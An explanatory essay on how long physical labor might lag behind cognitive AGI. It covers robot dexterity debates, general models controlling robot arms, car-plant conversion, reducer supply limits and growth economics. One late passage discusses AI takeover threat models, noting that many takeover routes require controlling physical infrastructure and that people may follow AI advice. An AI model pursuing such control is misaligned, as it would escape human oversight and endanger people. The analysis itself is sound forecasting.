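# The Time Lag Between Cognitive AGI and the Automation of Physical Labor

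## What is the gap between AI that does remote work and robots that do physical work?

The time lag between cognitive AGI and the automation of physical labor is the period when AI could do nearly everything people do at a computer, but people still did most physical work. Nobody knows how long it would last. Some researchers expect a few years and others expect decades. Its length would affect economic growth, military power and how long AI systems would depend on people.

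Cognitive AGI (hereafter "AGI") means AI that can do essentially all the work a person could do remotely, at a competitive cost. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, counts work as remote if a person can do all of it from home with a computer, digital tools and an internet connection. Physical labor is work that needs a body or a machine on site. The lag runs from the arrival of AGI to the point where robots do most physical labor, so a few trades could always be done by people without lengthening it. "Robot" here means any actuator, a device that turns energy into motion, so a bolted-down arm counts as well as a humanoid.

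Epoch AI had the language model GPT-4o sort the tasks in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, and it classified about 34% as remote. The five most important tasks were all remote in only about 13% of occupations, so AGI alone would take over part of many jobs but all of relatively few.

### Three delays in one warehouse

Once AGI exists, software can handle purchasing, shift planning, customer complaints and accounts at a warehouse that ships household goods, but people still unload the trucks, pick the orders, clear jams and mop up spills.

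The capability delay is the time until robot bodies and the AI running them can do that floor work at all. For example, a robot has to pull a crushed carton out of the middle of a stack without bringing down the rest. This requires both good software and a gripper that can detect a slipping bottle.

The production delay is the time manufacturers need to make enough capable robots once a working design exists. One warehouse might need 200 robots, and other warehouses, farms, hospitals and building sites would need them too. Manufacturers would have to find enough motors, gears, batteries and factory space to build them all.

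The deployment delay starts when the robots are delivered. Someone has to install chargers, connect the robots to the stock system, redraw the aisles, satisfy the safety inspector and the insurer, and decide who comes out when a robot stops during the night shift. The owner may also have bought a new conveyor two years ago and be in no hurry to scrap it.

The delays overlap, so the lag is shorter than their sum. A carmaker can convert a plant while engineers are still debugging the robots' hands, and any work they finish before AGI arrives does not add to the lag.

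### Why cognitive work would probably go first

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that programmers could get a computer to play checkers at an adult's level far more easily than they could give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old, a contrast now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and on abstract reasoning only briefly, so the older skills feel effortless and we underestimate how hard they are. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, a researcher on the economics of AGI, noted the extreme case of arithmetic. People are so poorly suited to multiplication that early machines could beat them with a tiny fraction of a brain's computing power.

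Part of the paradox is out of date. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, robots beat human records in the 100, 400 and 1,500 meters and in the high jump, according to Gasgoo's *Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter Factories?* (2026). But robots still find it hard to handle objects and cope with surprises.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar give more specific reasons for the gap in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its publisher, Forethought, labels a rough research note. They use the title to mean accelerating physical growth in which robots and factories build more robots and factories, and they expect it to begin after AI has started to speed up its own research. One reason is that cognitive tasks in key fields, especially AI research, are less varied than physical tasks. Cognitive work also produces far more data, in documents, meeting notes and potentially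 screen recordings, and it avoids much real-world friction.

*China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), a Reuters report, shows how much work it takes to collect training data for robots. At a center in Liuzhou, in southern China, a dozen trainers wearing headsets steer humanoids through jobs such as sorting crates and packaging noodles, making recordings that can teach other robots. A novice trainer might get one usable movement in 300 attempts, and an experienced one might get one in 50. Three staff members told Reuters that the center, which is subsidized, had no clear way to become profitable.

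The point about a narrow range of tasks supports the idea that AI could automate AI research early. But AGI as defined above has to cover all remote work, from tax law to video editing, which is a wide range of tasks. The broader claim therefore depends mostly on the arguments from data and friction.

Even if AI that can do remote work and robots that can do physical work were developed at the same time, Davidson and Hadshar would still expect physical automation to lag, because software can be copied much faster than robots can be built. A developer that has trained a powerful AI system can soon run millions of copies in parallel, while a company that had perfected a humanoid robot would need years to build millions. They also estimate that the technologies behind AI improve faster. Computing power per dollar doubles about every two years and the efficiency of algorithms at least every year,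 while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double in efficiency. The range for robots is wide enough that this comparison is suggestive at best, which makes it a much weaker argument than the one about copying.

### Where the two sides stand in late 2026

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct measure of progress on remote work. It tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, most of them real past jobs, in fields including game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. The projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects.

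Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to the results table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. Fable 5.2 still failed on more than half the projects, so AGI has not arrived by this measure. Even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the index omits a good deal of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that need interaction with other people, projects whose results take time to show, and anything physical, such as local photography.

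The evidence on physical work consists of scattered company figures and press reports. The largest figures are for machines that do only one task. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from trailers and containers, and Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) reports that the fleet now unloads about 800,000 cases a week. In the warehouse example, Stretch could already take over much of the work at the loading dock, but it could not pick the orders or mop up the paint.

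Humanoid robots are meant to handle a wider range of tasks, but so far they have done less work. The best-documented case is Digit, a two-legged robot made by the Oregon company Agility, which works in the logistics firm GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. Digit lifts plastic totes off mobile robots and puts them on conveyors. GXO says it has moved more than 100,000 totes, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). The Stretch fleet moves about that many boxes in a day. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Digit because Agility lists only three robots at GXO, but it gives an idea of the difference in scale.

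*The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investor-oriented analysis by Nexithon Technologies, notes that Agility reported revenue of $174,362 for the first half of 2026. It also notes that GXO's chief executive said the company had not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expected one in a couple of years. Nobody publishes the share of tasks in which a person has to step in, which would be the closest equivalent to a Remote Labor Index for robots. GXO still plans to take up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids from the Texas company Apptronik over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

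BMW was expanding its tests of humanoid robots in factories in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and in Leipzig, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026). Factory robots can perform very well on a narrow task. In one eight-hour trial that Nexithon Technologies describes, a Chinese robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error and cut the cycle time for a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. But robots have trouble when something departs from the routine, half a dozen executives and researchers told Reuters. The robotics entrepreneur Tang Wenbin said at an industry panel in March 2026 that much of what the industry puts on show is "dancing disguised as working."

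Automation is further behind in homes. The Norwegian-American company 1X sells its NEO home robot for $20,000, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset runs it, according to the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). NEO has touch-sensitive hands with force control, but Vargas (2026) wrote in *Home robots can already walk* that it lacks autonomy reliable enough for everyday chores. The operator's job is itself remote work, so the two kinds of labor overlap here.

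Many of the humanoid robots sold so far do no ordinary work. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that buyers installed about 20,000 worldwide in 2025, but that only a few thousand were working and most of the rest were used for entertainment. A livestreamer in Hangzhou, who rents out his humanoid for about $443 a day to draw crowds at events such as exhibitions, called today's models "basically oversized toys" in *Chinese robots have captivated the world* (2026).

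*China can build humanoids at scale* (Chan, 2026, Associated Press) reports that some experts think demand for humanoids now lags behind the capacity to build them. If they are right, the capability delay is the main constraint today, at least for humanoids. That could change quickly, because AI that could run the existing robots well would turn a glut into a shortage, and the production delay would become the main constraint. The software shows signs of improving. On RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test that Anthropic ran itself, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, though simulation is much more forgiving than a real workplace.

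### Why the length of the lag matters

Economic growth is the most studied reason. Epoch AI estimated what would happen to US output if AI automated remote work and robots automated nothing. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one kind of work can stand in for another. Epoch AI's model combines remote labor R and non-remote labor N into output Y:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with elasticity σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

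Here A stands for technology and α for the weight of remote work, 34% at the start. At an elasticity of 0.5, the pessimistic case, output reaches a ceiling no matter how many digital workers the data centers add. If the amount of physical work, N, stays fixed, the ceiling is 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times the starting level. If half of the displaced remote workers move into physical jobs, as Epoch AI assumes, the ceiling rises to about 1.9 times, and further growth depends on robots. At an elasticity of 10, output grows more than tenfold without any robots, so the lag hardly matters for growth.

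Epoch AI considers the optimistic case more likely, largely because US output fell by only about 9% in early 2020, when roughly a third of workers began working from home. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of those people kept doing the same tasks from home, which is a poor guide to whether more software can make up for fewer bricklayers. Epoch AI acknowledges that many tasks may have been suitable for remote work all along. Shulman's account of computing history is another reason for caution. He says the world now does billions of times more arithmetic than human calculators once did, but the economic gains were far smaller because other inputs did not keep up.

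The lag also affects the balance of power between countries. Shulman argues that a country that holds back from a robot-driven expansion risks facing rivals with economies ten, then a hundred, then a thousand times the size of its own. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. A long lag makes that easier to imagine, because it gives a country with more factories time to catch up with one that has better software.

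The lag would also affect science. Davidson and Hadshar expect progress in some technologies to speed up only once physical growth is under way, because researchers need to have equipment built for their experiments. Faster physical growth would in turn supply more energy and chips for AI.

During the lag, AI systems depend on people to run the power stations, repair the data centers and build the chip factories. Davidson and Hadshar note that many routes to an AI takeover require control of new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth would, other things equal, bring the danger sooner. It is less clear how much protection a long lag offers, since people may do what the AI advises. The physical economy could also grow during the lag. In the first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, manual workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems coach them in real time. They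 guess that better workers, better-run firms and an influx of former office staff could together raise physical output about tenfold before robots replace anyone, though they stress how uncertain that figure is.

### The main views

Shulman expects AI to solve robot control quickly and set off a rush to build billions of robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect a somewhat slower start, in which the number of robots at first doubles every year or every few years, then grows faster. Damon Binder, who helped suggest one of the methods behind their estimate, also expects the buildout to take years. Epoch AI thinks much knowledge work may well be automated before physical jobs, but doubts that physical work would hold back growth much in the meantime. Sceptics of a fast buildout expect robots to need decades to take over most physical labor, even with AGI's help.

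## Would an AI that can do all remote work also be able to run robots?

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, thinks an AI that can do all remote work could probably also run robots, which would make the capability delay short. He made this argument in July 2026 and again a month later in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Some prominent roboticists expect skilled robot hands to take far longer, although they mostly criticize how companies train robots today.

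### Binder's argument

People already do some physical work remotely. Technicians have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons can operate through robots. An AI that could do all remote work would have to match these people, so it would need to control machines in real time, reason about space, predict how objects will move and learn on the job. Binder argues that it could then learn to operate most machines much as a person does, becoming passable within hours and proficient within months.

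How much this proves depends on what counts as remote work. If it includes steering a robot through a headset, an AI that can do all remote work can run robots almost by definition. If it means office work, there is a real gap between that and running robots, because a robot holding a slipping glass must react immediately, while an animator can spend an hour on one second of movement. Binder accepts that an AI could in principle do programming and paperwork without being able to run machines, but thinks AI is unlikely to develop that way. Today's large models are too slow for fine control, and some companies already pair them with faster control software. Most grasps take only a second or two, so a fleet of robot arms could practice them a huge number of times.

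The robot's body must also be physically capable of the work. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, is a good test of the hardware, though not the software, because the person supplies the intelligence. For instance, an operator has used 1X's NEO to load a dishwasher and fold laundry. Such demonstrations probably understate what the body can do, because controlling a robot through a headset is clumsy. So far, humanoid demonstrations have consisted mostly of slow, light housework, with no digging or power tools.

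Binder also argues that robots do not need hands as good as ours. A factory can bolt a welding torch onto a robot's arm. People with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch, farm, weld and work in construction. Engineers can also redesign the work. They can fit equipment with guide pins and with connectors that a robot can plug in, or have a robot swap out a whole broken module so that it can be repaired on a bench. Such redesign would help much more in new factories than in old ones.

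### How much of the work needs hands?

Binder tried to estimate what labor an industrial economy would need if it existed mainly to build more robots and factories. He started with US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and replaced the human labor in them with the robots and chips he thinks could do it. The resulting economy is mostly construction, machinery, electrical equipment and other heavy industry, and has almost no waiters, teachers or carers. He then used O*NET to split the occupations into activities, weighted each activity by the number of people who perform it, and sorted the activities into types himself.

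| Type of work | Share of labor | How Binder would automate it |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded, or possible to do remotely | about 53% | AI software |
| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% | Sensors on the machine, with AI in control |
| Inspecting and measuring | 8% | Fixed sensors, drones or four-legged robots |
| Manual work in factories | about 16% | Robot arms, grippers and wheeled robots |
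| Manual work in the field | about 11% | Construction machines with robot arms |
| Manual maintenance and repair | about 6% | Roughly humanoid robots |

Manual work makes up 33% of the total. About half of this manual work is in factories, 32% is in the field, and 18% is maintenance and repair. Factory work is the easiest to automate because engineers can remove most of the variation. Repair is the hardest because breakdowns differ and often happen in cramped places. Binder guesses that today's robots couldn't do a few percent of all the tasks even with AGI controlling them, and that a larger share would be awkward. He thinks engineers could solve most of these problems during the several years it would take to build enough robots, so the limits on what robots can do would add little to the lag.

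The percentages are less reliable than they look. One person drew the categories, and many activities fit more than one. For example, reading a gauge is inspection, but the technician may have to climb a ladder to reach it. Binder counts the share of each occupation's tasks that are manual, which may differ from the share of working hours. He also acknowledges that he has not graded construction work task by task. A small share of the work can hold up the rest, since a factory with robots for 94% of its labor still stops if a pump fails and nobody can replace it.

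Binder's imagined economy leaves out most hospitals, restaurants and homes, where a lot of physical labor takes place. This is its biggest limitation as a guide to the length of the lag, because robots could be building factories well before they did most physical labor.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) scored 19,000 O*NET tasks across the US labor market on features such as tacit knowledge and the amount of data available. Maintenance, agriculture and construction ranked least exposed to AI. That fits Binder's view that repair and field work are harder than factory work, but the index starts from Moravec's paradox, so the result partly reflects that assumption.

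### Why some roboticists expect a long wait

Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory and warehouse robots, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that human dexterity depends on touch. He notes that the hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes an experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pull a match from a box and light it, and four times as long when her fingertips were numbed.

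Tesla and Figure were training humanoids on video of people's hands, which contains no touch data. Brooks points out that speech recognition and image labeling also learned from data, but they built on decades of engineering for recording and transmitting sound and pictures. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch. He thinks the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, and he calls the idea that humanoids will take over people's manual jobs within decades "pure fantasy thinking." He does expect plenty of robots called humanoids within fifteen years, but he thinks many will have wheels and simple grippers and do specialized jobs.

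Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, argues in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025) that robotics lacks training data. A person would need about 100,000 years to take in the text and images used to train a large AI model. Robots need video matched with motion commands, and the largest such dataset at the time held about one year's worth. Simulators work well for walking and flying but get friction and tiny deformations wrong, and researchers cannot yet extract precise finger movements from online videos. Goldberg would rather use conventional engineering to get robots into paid work and record what they do. His company, Ambi Robotics, collected 22 years of data in four years of sorting packages.

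He disputes forecasts that humanoids will replace factory workers within a few years, according to The Robot Report, but he accepts that general-purpose robots will come, without giving a date. The 100,000-year figure holds only if nobody speeds up data collection. A fleet of 100,000 robots working around the clock would record 100,000 years of data in one year, although data from sorting packages would help little with plumbing.

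Both arguments are mainly about today's methods. Replying to readers, Brooks narrowed his claim to training with ordinary cameras alone, and to jobs that nobody has restructured to suit the robot. Restructuring jobs is a large part of Binder's plan. Binder cites the same kind of numbing experiment, but he takes it to show that people who lose the feeling in their fingertips can still do most things, if clumsily. A robot that took four times as long as a person could still do about as much in a week, because it could work all 168 hours while most people work about 40. An AI that learned new tasks from a few examples, as people do, would not need the 100,000 years of recordings in Goldberg's data gap.

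Other obstacles would remain even with AGI. Someone would still have to develop touch sensors that survive factory use, and testing how long parts last takes time, however skilled the engineer. Brooks also warns that a walking robot twice the size needs about eight times the energy to balance, so it can badly injure anyone nearby when it falls. Robots on wheels mostly avoid this danger.

### What robots could do by late 2026

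In September 2025, Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust.AI, published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a set of 15 everyday challenges for robot makers, such as using a key and making a peanut butter sandwich. He thought the challenges would require new techniques and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within months, Physical Intelligence, a company that makes AI models for robots, had completed 11 of the 15, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

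Physical Intelligence's robots had no force sensors. A camera near the fingers shows how far the rubber or the object bends, and Holson thinks the AI judges the force from that. He had expected both the key and the peanut butter tasks to need force sensing, so the result counts against Brooks's claim about cameras. It is weaker evidence of general skill. The robots succeeded only 52% of the time on average, as the company reported in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), and it collected new data for each task, though usually less than nine hours of it. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and could not peel an orange without a tool. Holson said that a different table, lighting or sock might make the robot fail. He now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15.

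Physical Intelligence's next model, described in *π0.7* (2026), needed less training for each task. It folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although none of its laundry data came from those arms, and succeeded as often as expert human operators did on their first try with them. When asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, which barely appeared in its training data, it did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps.

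The most direct evidence for Binder's view is *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., November 2026). A team at Apple gave Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model, camera images and direct control of a robot arm, but no demonstrations or ready-made skills such as grasping. It succeeded in 104 of 108 trials across 12 tasks, compared with 49 and 30 for two models built for robots. When a book lay too flat to grip, Claude first pushed it to the edge of the table. The comparison somewhat favors Claude because one of the robot models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, was already a year and a half old.

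General models also got better at running robots as they improved overall. On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, the Apple setup succeeded 35% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5, 83% with Opus 5.5 and 86% with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In *VIA* (2026), which used OpenAI's Codex agent, success rose from 38% to 73% and then 100% with successively stronger models.

Stronger models also lost less performance when given poorer sensor data. Without depth data or camera calibration, Opus 5.5 fell from 83% to 76%, while the smaller Haiku 5.5 fell from 52% to 11%. This supports Binder's claim that intelligence can make up for a worse body, though losing depth data differs from lacking a sense of touch. The Apple results also weaken Goldberg's argument. When the AI could keep notes on its attempts, practice raised its success on 42 two-armed tasks from 26% to 84% without human demonstrations.

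The method is still slow, and Bagherieh and colleagues do not consider it practical yet. Successful trials with the real arm took 280 seconds on average. The movements took 69 seconds and the arm spent the rest of the time waiting for the model's output, so a faster model would remove most of the delay.

The remaining failures are mostly physical. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang et al., 2026) examined failed actions when GPT-6 Astra controlled robots on 12 benchmarks. Only 0.2% of the failures came from acting on the wrong object or in the wrong order. The usual problems were gripping objects, lining up tight-fitting parts and avoiding collisions in cluttered scenes. The model fixed 58% of its failures before the attempt ended.

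*MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in simulation. GPT-6.1 Sol, with no robot training, succeeded on 52% of two-armed tasks involving kinds of objects missing from the robot training data, twice the rate of the best specially trained model. But it succeeded on only 27% of tasks that involved passing an object from one arm to the other and 13% of those with hinged or sliding parts. Brooks seems right that contact is the hard part, although robots have got further with cameras than his essay suggested.

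### What robots still cannot do

None of these tests covers the hardest work on Binder's own list. One example is routing the wire harness, the bundle of cables that runs through a car. Machines can cut, strip and crimp the wires, but none can route a whole harness. Another is work that people do by feel, such as reaching behind a flange to plug in a connector. A wrist camera is little help if the flange blocks its view, and today's grippers have almost no sense of touch.

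Forceful work is probably easier. Some industrial arms can lift 2,300 kilograms, and a machine can clamp itself to something solid before it pushes. But Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reports that humanoids had trouble hammering nails in August 2026. Holson's harder second set of tasks, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, also includes driving a nail flush.

Reliability may take the longest to achieve. The Apple arm failed about once in 27 trials, which at its current speed would be about four failures per eight-hour shift. Binder thinks occasional failures are acceptable if the AI notices and corrects them. That is reasonable if the robot drops a carton, but not if it drops a patient. Holson points out that Waymo's cars were driving on roads in 2009, but he could not buy a ride until 2024. AGI could fix faults faster than Waymo's engineers did, but rare faults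 only show up after many hours of operation.

On this evidence, the capability delay would probably be short for factory work, where engineers can design around a robot's weaknesses. It could last years for repairs in old buildings and for care work.

### People doing the leftover work

Binder replies that people could do whatever robots cannot, and that if people still had to handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This assumes that people who lose other jobs can move to where the leftover work is and learn to do it. The AI coaching that Davidson and Hadshar describe could help, but the leftover tasks would often be ones that people do by feel, which are hard to teach in words. Physical Intelligence makes this point about robots, comparing them to a violin student for whom verbal instructions are only a starting point.

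Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of a roughly tenfold gain in output before robots take over, in their Forethought note, multiplies three factors:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or about 10

The factor for better workers comes from studies in which the very best workers in a firm produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Davidson and Hadshar use 2, the top of that range, and assume AI could bring nearly everyone up to the level of the best. They allow that AI might coach people to outperform today's best workers, but some of the difference between workers must come from strength, practice and natural ability.

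The factor of 3 is the gap between top firms and average ones. Top firms may also have better machines, products and staff, and advice from an AI would not supply the machines. If their staff are better, the estimate counts part of the same advantage twice.

The last factor has the least support. Davidson and Hadshar say only that an influx of former office workers "could easily be another 2X." Doubling a factory's workforce would not double its output without more machines and materials. If each of the three factors were 1.5, output would rise about 3.4-fold.

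## How fast could useful robots be produced and put to work?

Even if AGI could run robots well from its first day, it would have few robots to run. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. The quickest way to make far more would probably be to convert existing factories, especially car plants.

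### Converting the car industry

Shulman argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that car factories could be converted to make robots. At the time, robot makers were building hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, while carmakers were building over 60 million cars a year and taking in more than $2 trillion. He said car factories could make a billion human-sized robots a year if they produced the same total weight of robots as they now do of cars. As a precedent, he cited the Second World War, when American industry switched to military production over several years without help from AI.

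He expects AGI to do the engineering and management, and to coach human workers until there are enough robots. In his 80,000 Hours interview a year later, he added that chip companies expand more slowly than they could because they fear a fall in demand and because skilled staff take time to recruit and train. He thinks neither problem would hold back a robot boom run by AGI. On the podcast he suggested that robots could be doing more physical work than people within a year. This is the fastest estimate discussed here, but he did not say how long it would take to refit the plants.

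Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), set out the arithmetic:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

135 billion kg × 50% ÷ 80 kg per robot ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, estimates that converted plants could make about a billion robots a year, based on his guess that they would convert at 50% efficiency. He thinks they might reach that output in under five years, though he says it could take much longer. Without conversion, an industry that made 10,000 robots a year and doubled its production every year would need 17 years to reach a billion a year. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than anything in the past.

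Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, agreed with Todd that the war was the right comparison for a buildout run by people. He thought that production of combat aircraft had grown about tenfold in a year or two and then roughly doubled each year. He suggested that robot production might grow tenfold every year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. That is faster than the aircraft growth he described, since two years of tenfold growth followed by three of doubling would give only 8 million robots a year. He guessed that with superintelligent AI in charge, reaching a billion would take about one year.

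A reader of Todd's post objected that factories are rarely the constraint. Car plants depend on many suppliers for motors, pumps and seats, and a shortage at any of them can stop production. Robots also need much more precise joints than cars do, and someone has to calibrate each one. The reader's estimate of 20 years to reach mass production is only a guess, but Denain and Rivière's work supports the point about parts.

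### Parts may matter more than factories

Denain and Rivière suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, setting off a demand shock, and ask how many the world could be making by the end of 2030. They first look at how past shocks changed the growth of yearly production.

| Demand shock | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 |
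| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0x | 1.7x | 1.7 |
| Small attack drones, Ukraine war | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0x | 4.65x | 4.7 |

One estimate uses a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, a range that excludes drones at one end and rubber at the other. Assuming the world is making about 200,000 humanoid robots a year when the shock begins, production would reach 10 to 30 million a year three years later.

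They then checked whether factories and suppliers could keep up. Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China if cost doesn't matter, and two years or more in most Western countries. Refitting a US car plant takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with roughly 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The car industry could easily spare that many workers.

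Denain and Rivière's figures for floor space also cast doubt on Todd's method. Agility hopes to make 10,000 humanoids a year in a 70,000-square-foot factory. They assume it will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. Car plants make about 0.1 cars per square foot, so a robot may need almost as much factory space as a car, despite weighing far less. At that rate, converting every car plant in the world would yield roughly 80 million humanoids a year, about a tenth of Todd's figure. This estimate rests on one small plant's target, and a larger plant could well use its space better.

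The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list has six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else bought any. The supply of torque sensors and precise position sensors would be enough for 1.25 million. Hands as complex as those on Tesla's Optimus humanoid could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

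Making reducers doesn't require the ultra-clean factories that chips need, and Denain and Rivière think suppliers could raise output 10- to 30-fold after a shock. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck.

They assume that ordinary people manage and staff the whole effort and that robots do not help build robots. Their estimate is therefore closer to a lower bound than a forecast for a world with AGI. AGI might design a robot that needs fewer gearboxes, but manufacturers would still need more machines to cut the gears.

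Todd's and Epoch AI's estimates differ partly because they cover different time spans. Suppose yearly humanoid production reaches 7.5 million, the middle of the plausible range, after three years and then doubles every six months. It would reach 120 million after five years. To reach a billion by then, it would have to double about every three and a half months.

### Tesla's conversion and the 2026 figures

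Tesla is now converting part of a car factory to build robots. It stopped making the Model S and Model X in Fremont, California, in early May 2026 to make room for Optimus, and stripped out the old lines in 46 days, according to Auto24's *Tesla розібрала свій автозавод у Фремонті*. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that Tesla was building several hundred robots a week by August. By late October, it had installed most of a line designed to build a million a year. So far, this fits Epoch AI's range for refitting a plant.

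Getting the line up to full speed is taking longer. Elon Musk expects it to take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Suppliers have struggled to maintain quality at volume, and Tesla's engineers are still changing the hands and worrying about the custom gears. Tesla doesn't expect to deliver robots to outside customers until around the end of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). AGI could shorten the part of this delay caused by the unfinished design, but the shortage of good parts would be harder to fix, as Todd's reader warned.

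Worldwide production is growing about as fast as Epoch AI's trend implied, but the counts differ. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put shipments at over 22,000 in the first half of the year. GDN Online reported a count of 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reported a claim by the head of a Chinese industry body that shipments exceeded 40,000 in China alone. If Counterpoint's projection of 50,000 for the full year is right, yearly production has been doubling about every seven months.

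Manufacturers shipped 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter, but theme parks, shops and public venues drove most of the growth, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. These sales are weak evidence of how quickly factories would buy robots that could do factory work. Smart Analytics Global expects shipments to reach half a million a year by 2030, well below what Epoch AI considers achievable after a demand shock.

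Epoch AI also released a set of forecasting questions with the prediction site Metaculus. Forecasters expected four or five robotics companies to be worth over $100 billion before 2032. This suggests they expected a large industry, but valuations are a poor guide to how many robots will be working.

### How many robots would be enough?

The world has about 3.5 billion workers. If roughly two-thirds of their work is physical, as Epoch AI's task count implies for the US, robots would have to replace about 1.2 billion workers to do more than half of it. A robot that works day and night can cover about three people's shifts, so roughly 400 million robots would be enough. The table below uses the same three-to-one ratio and Todd's assumption that a robot lasts three years.

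| Yearly production | Robots in existence after three years | Workers they could replace | Share of world workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (today's reducer limit) | 1.5 million | 4.5 million | 0.1% |
| 7.5 million (Epoch AI's plausible range) | 22.5 million | 68 million | 2% |
| 120 million (the illustration above) | 360 million | 1.1 billion | 31% |
| 1 billion (Todd) | 3 billion | 9 billion | over 250% |

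Even the plausible outcome of a wartime-style effort would therefore replace only about one worker in fifty. The production delay depends mainly on how fast production grows after that. If yearly production kept doubling every six months from 7.5 million, the world would have 400 million robots about three years later, or six years after the demand shock. If it doubled every year, reaching 400 million would take about eight years from the shock.

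These figures cover only humanoids and leave out work that robot arms, driverless trucks and other machines could do. But the founder of the Chinese robot maker UBTech said humanoids in factories were "only half as efficient as humans," according to MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. If that remained true, the world would need 800 million robots, but at these growth rates the second 400 million would take only another six to twelve months.

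### When robots build robots

In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly the number of robots could double once robots can build more robots and factories. They assume today's machines and plenty of cheap AI to run them.

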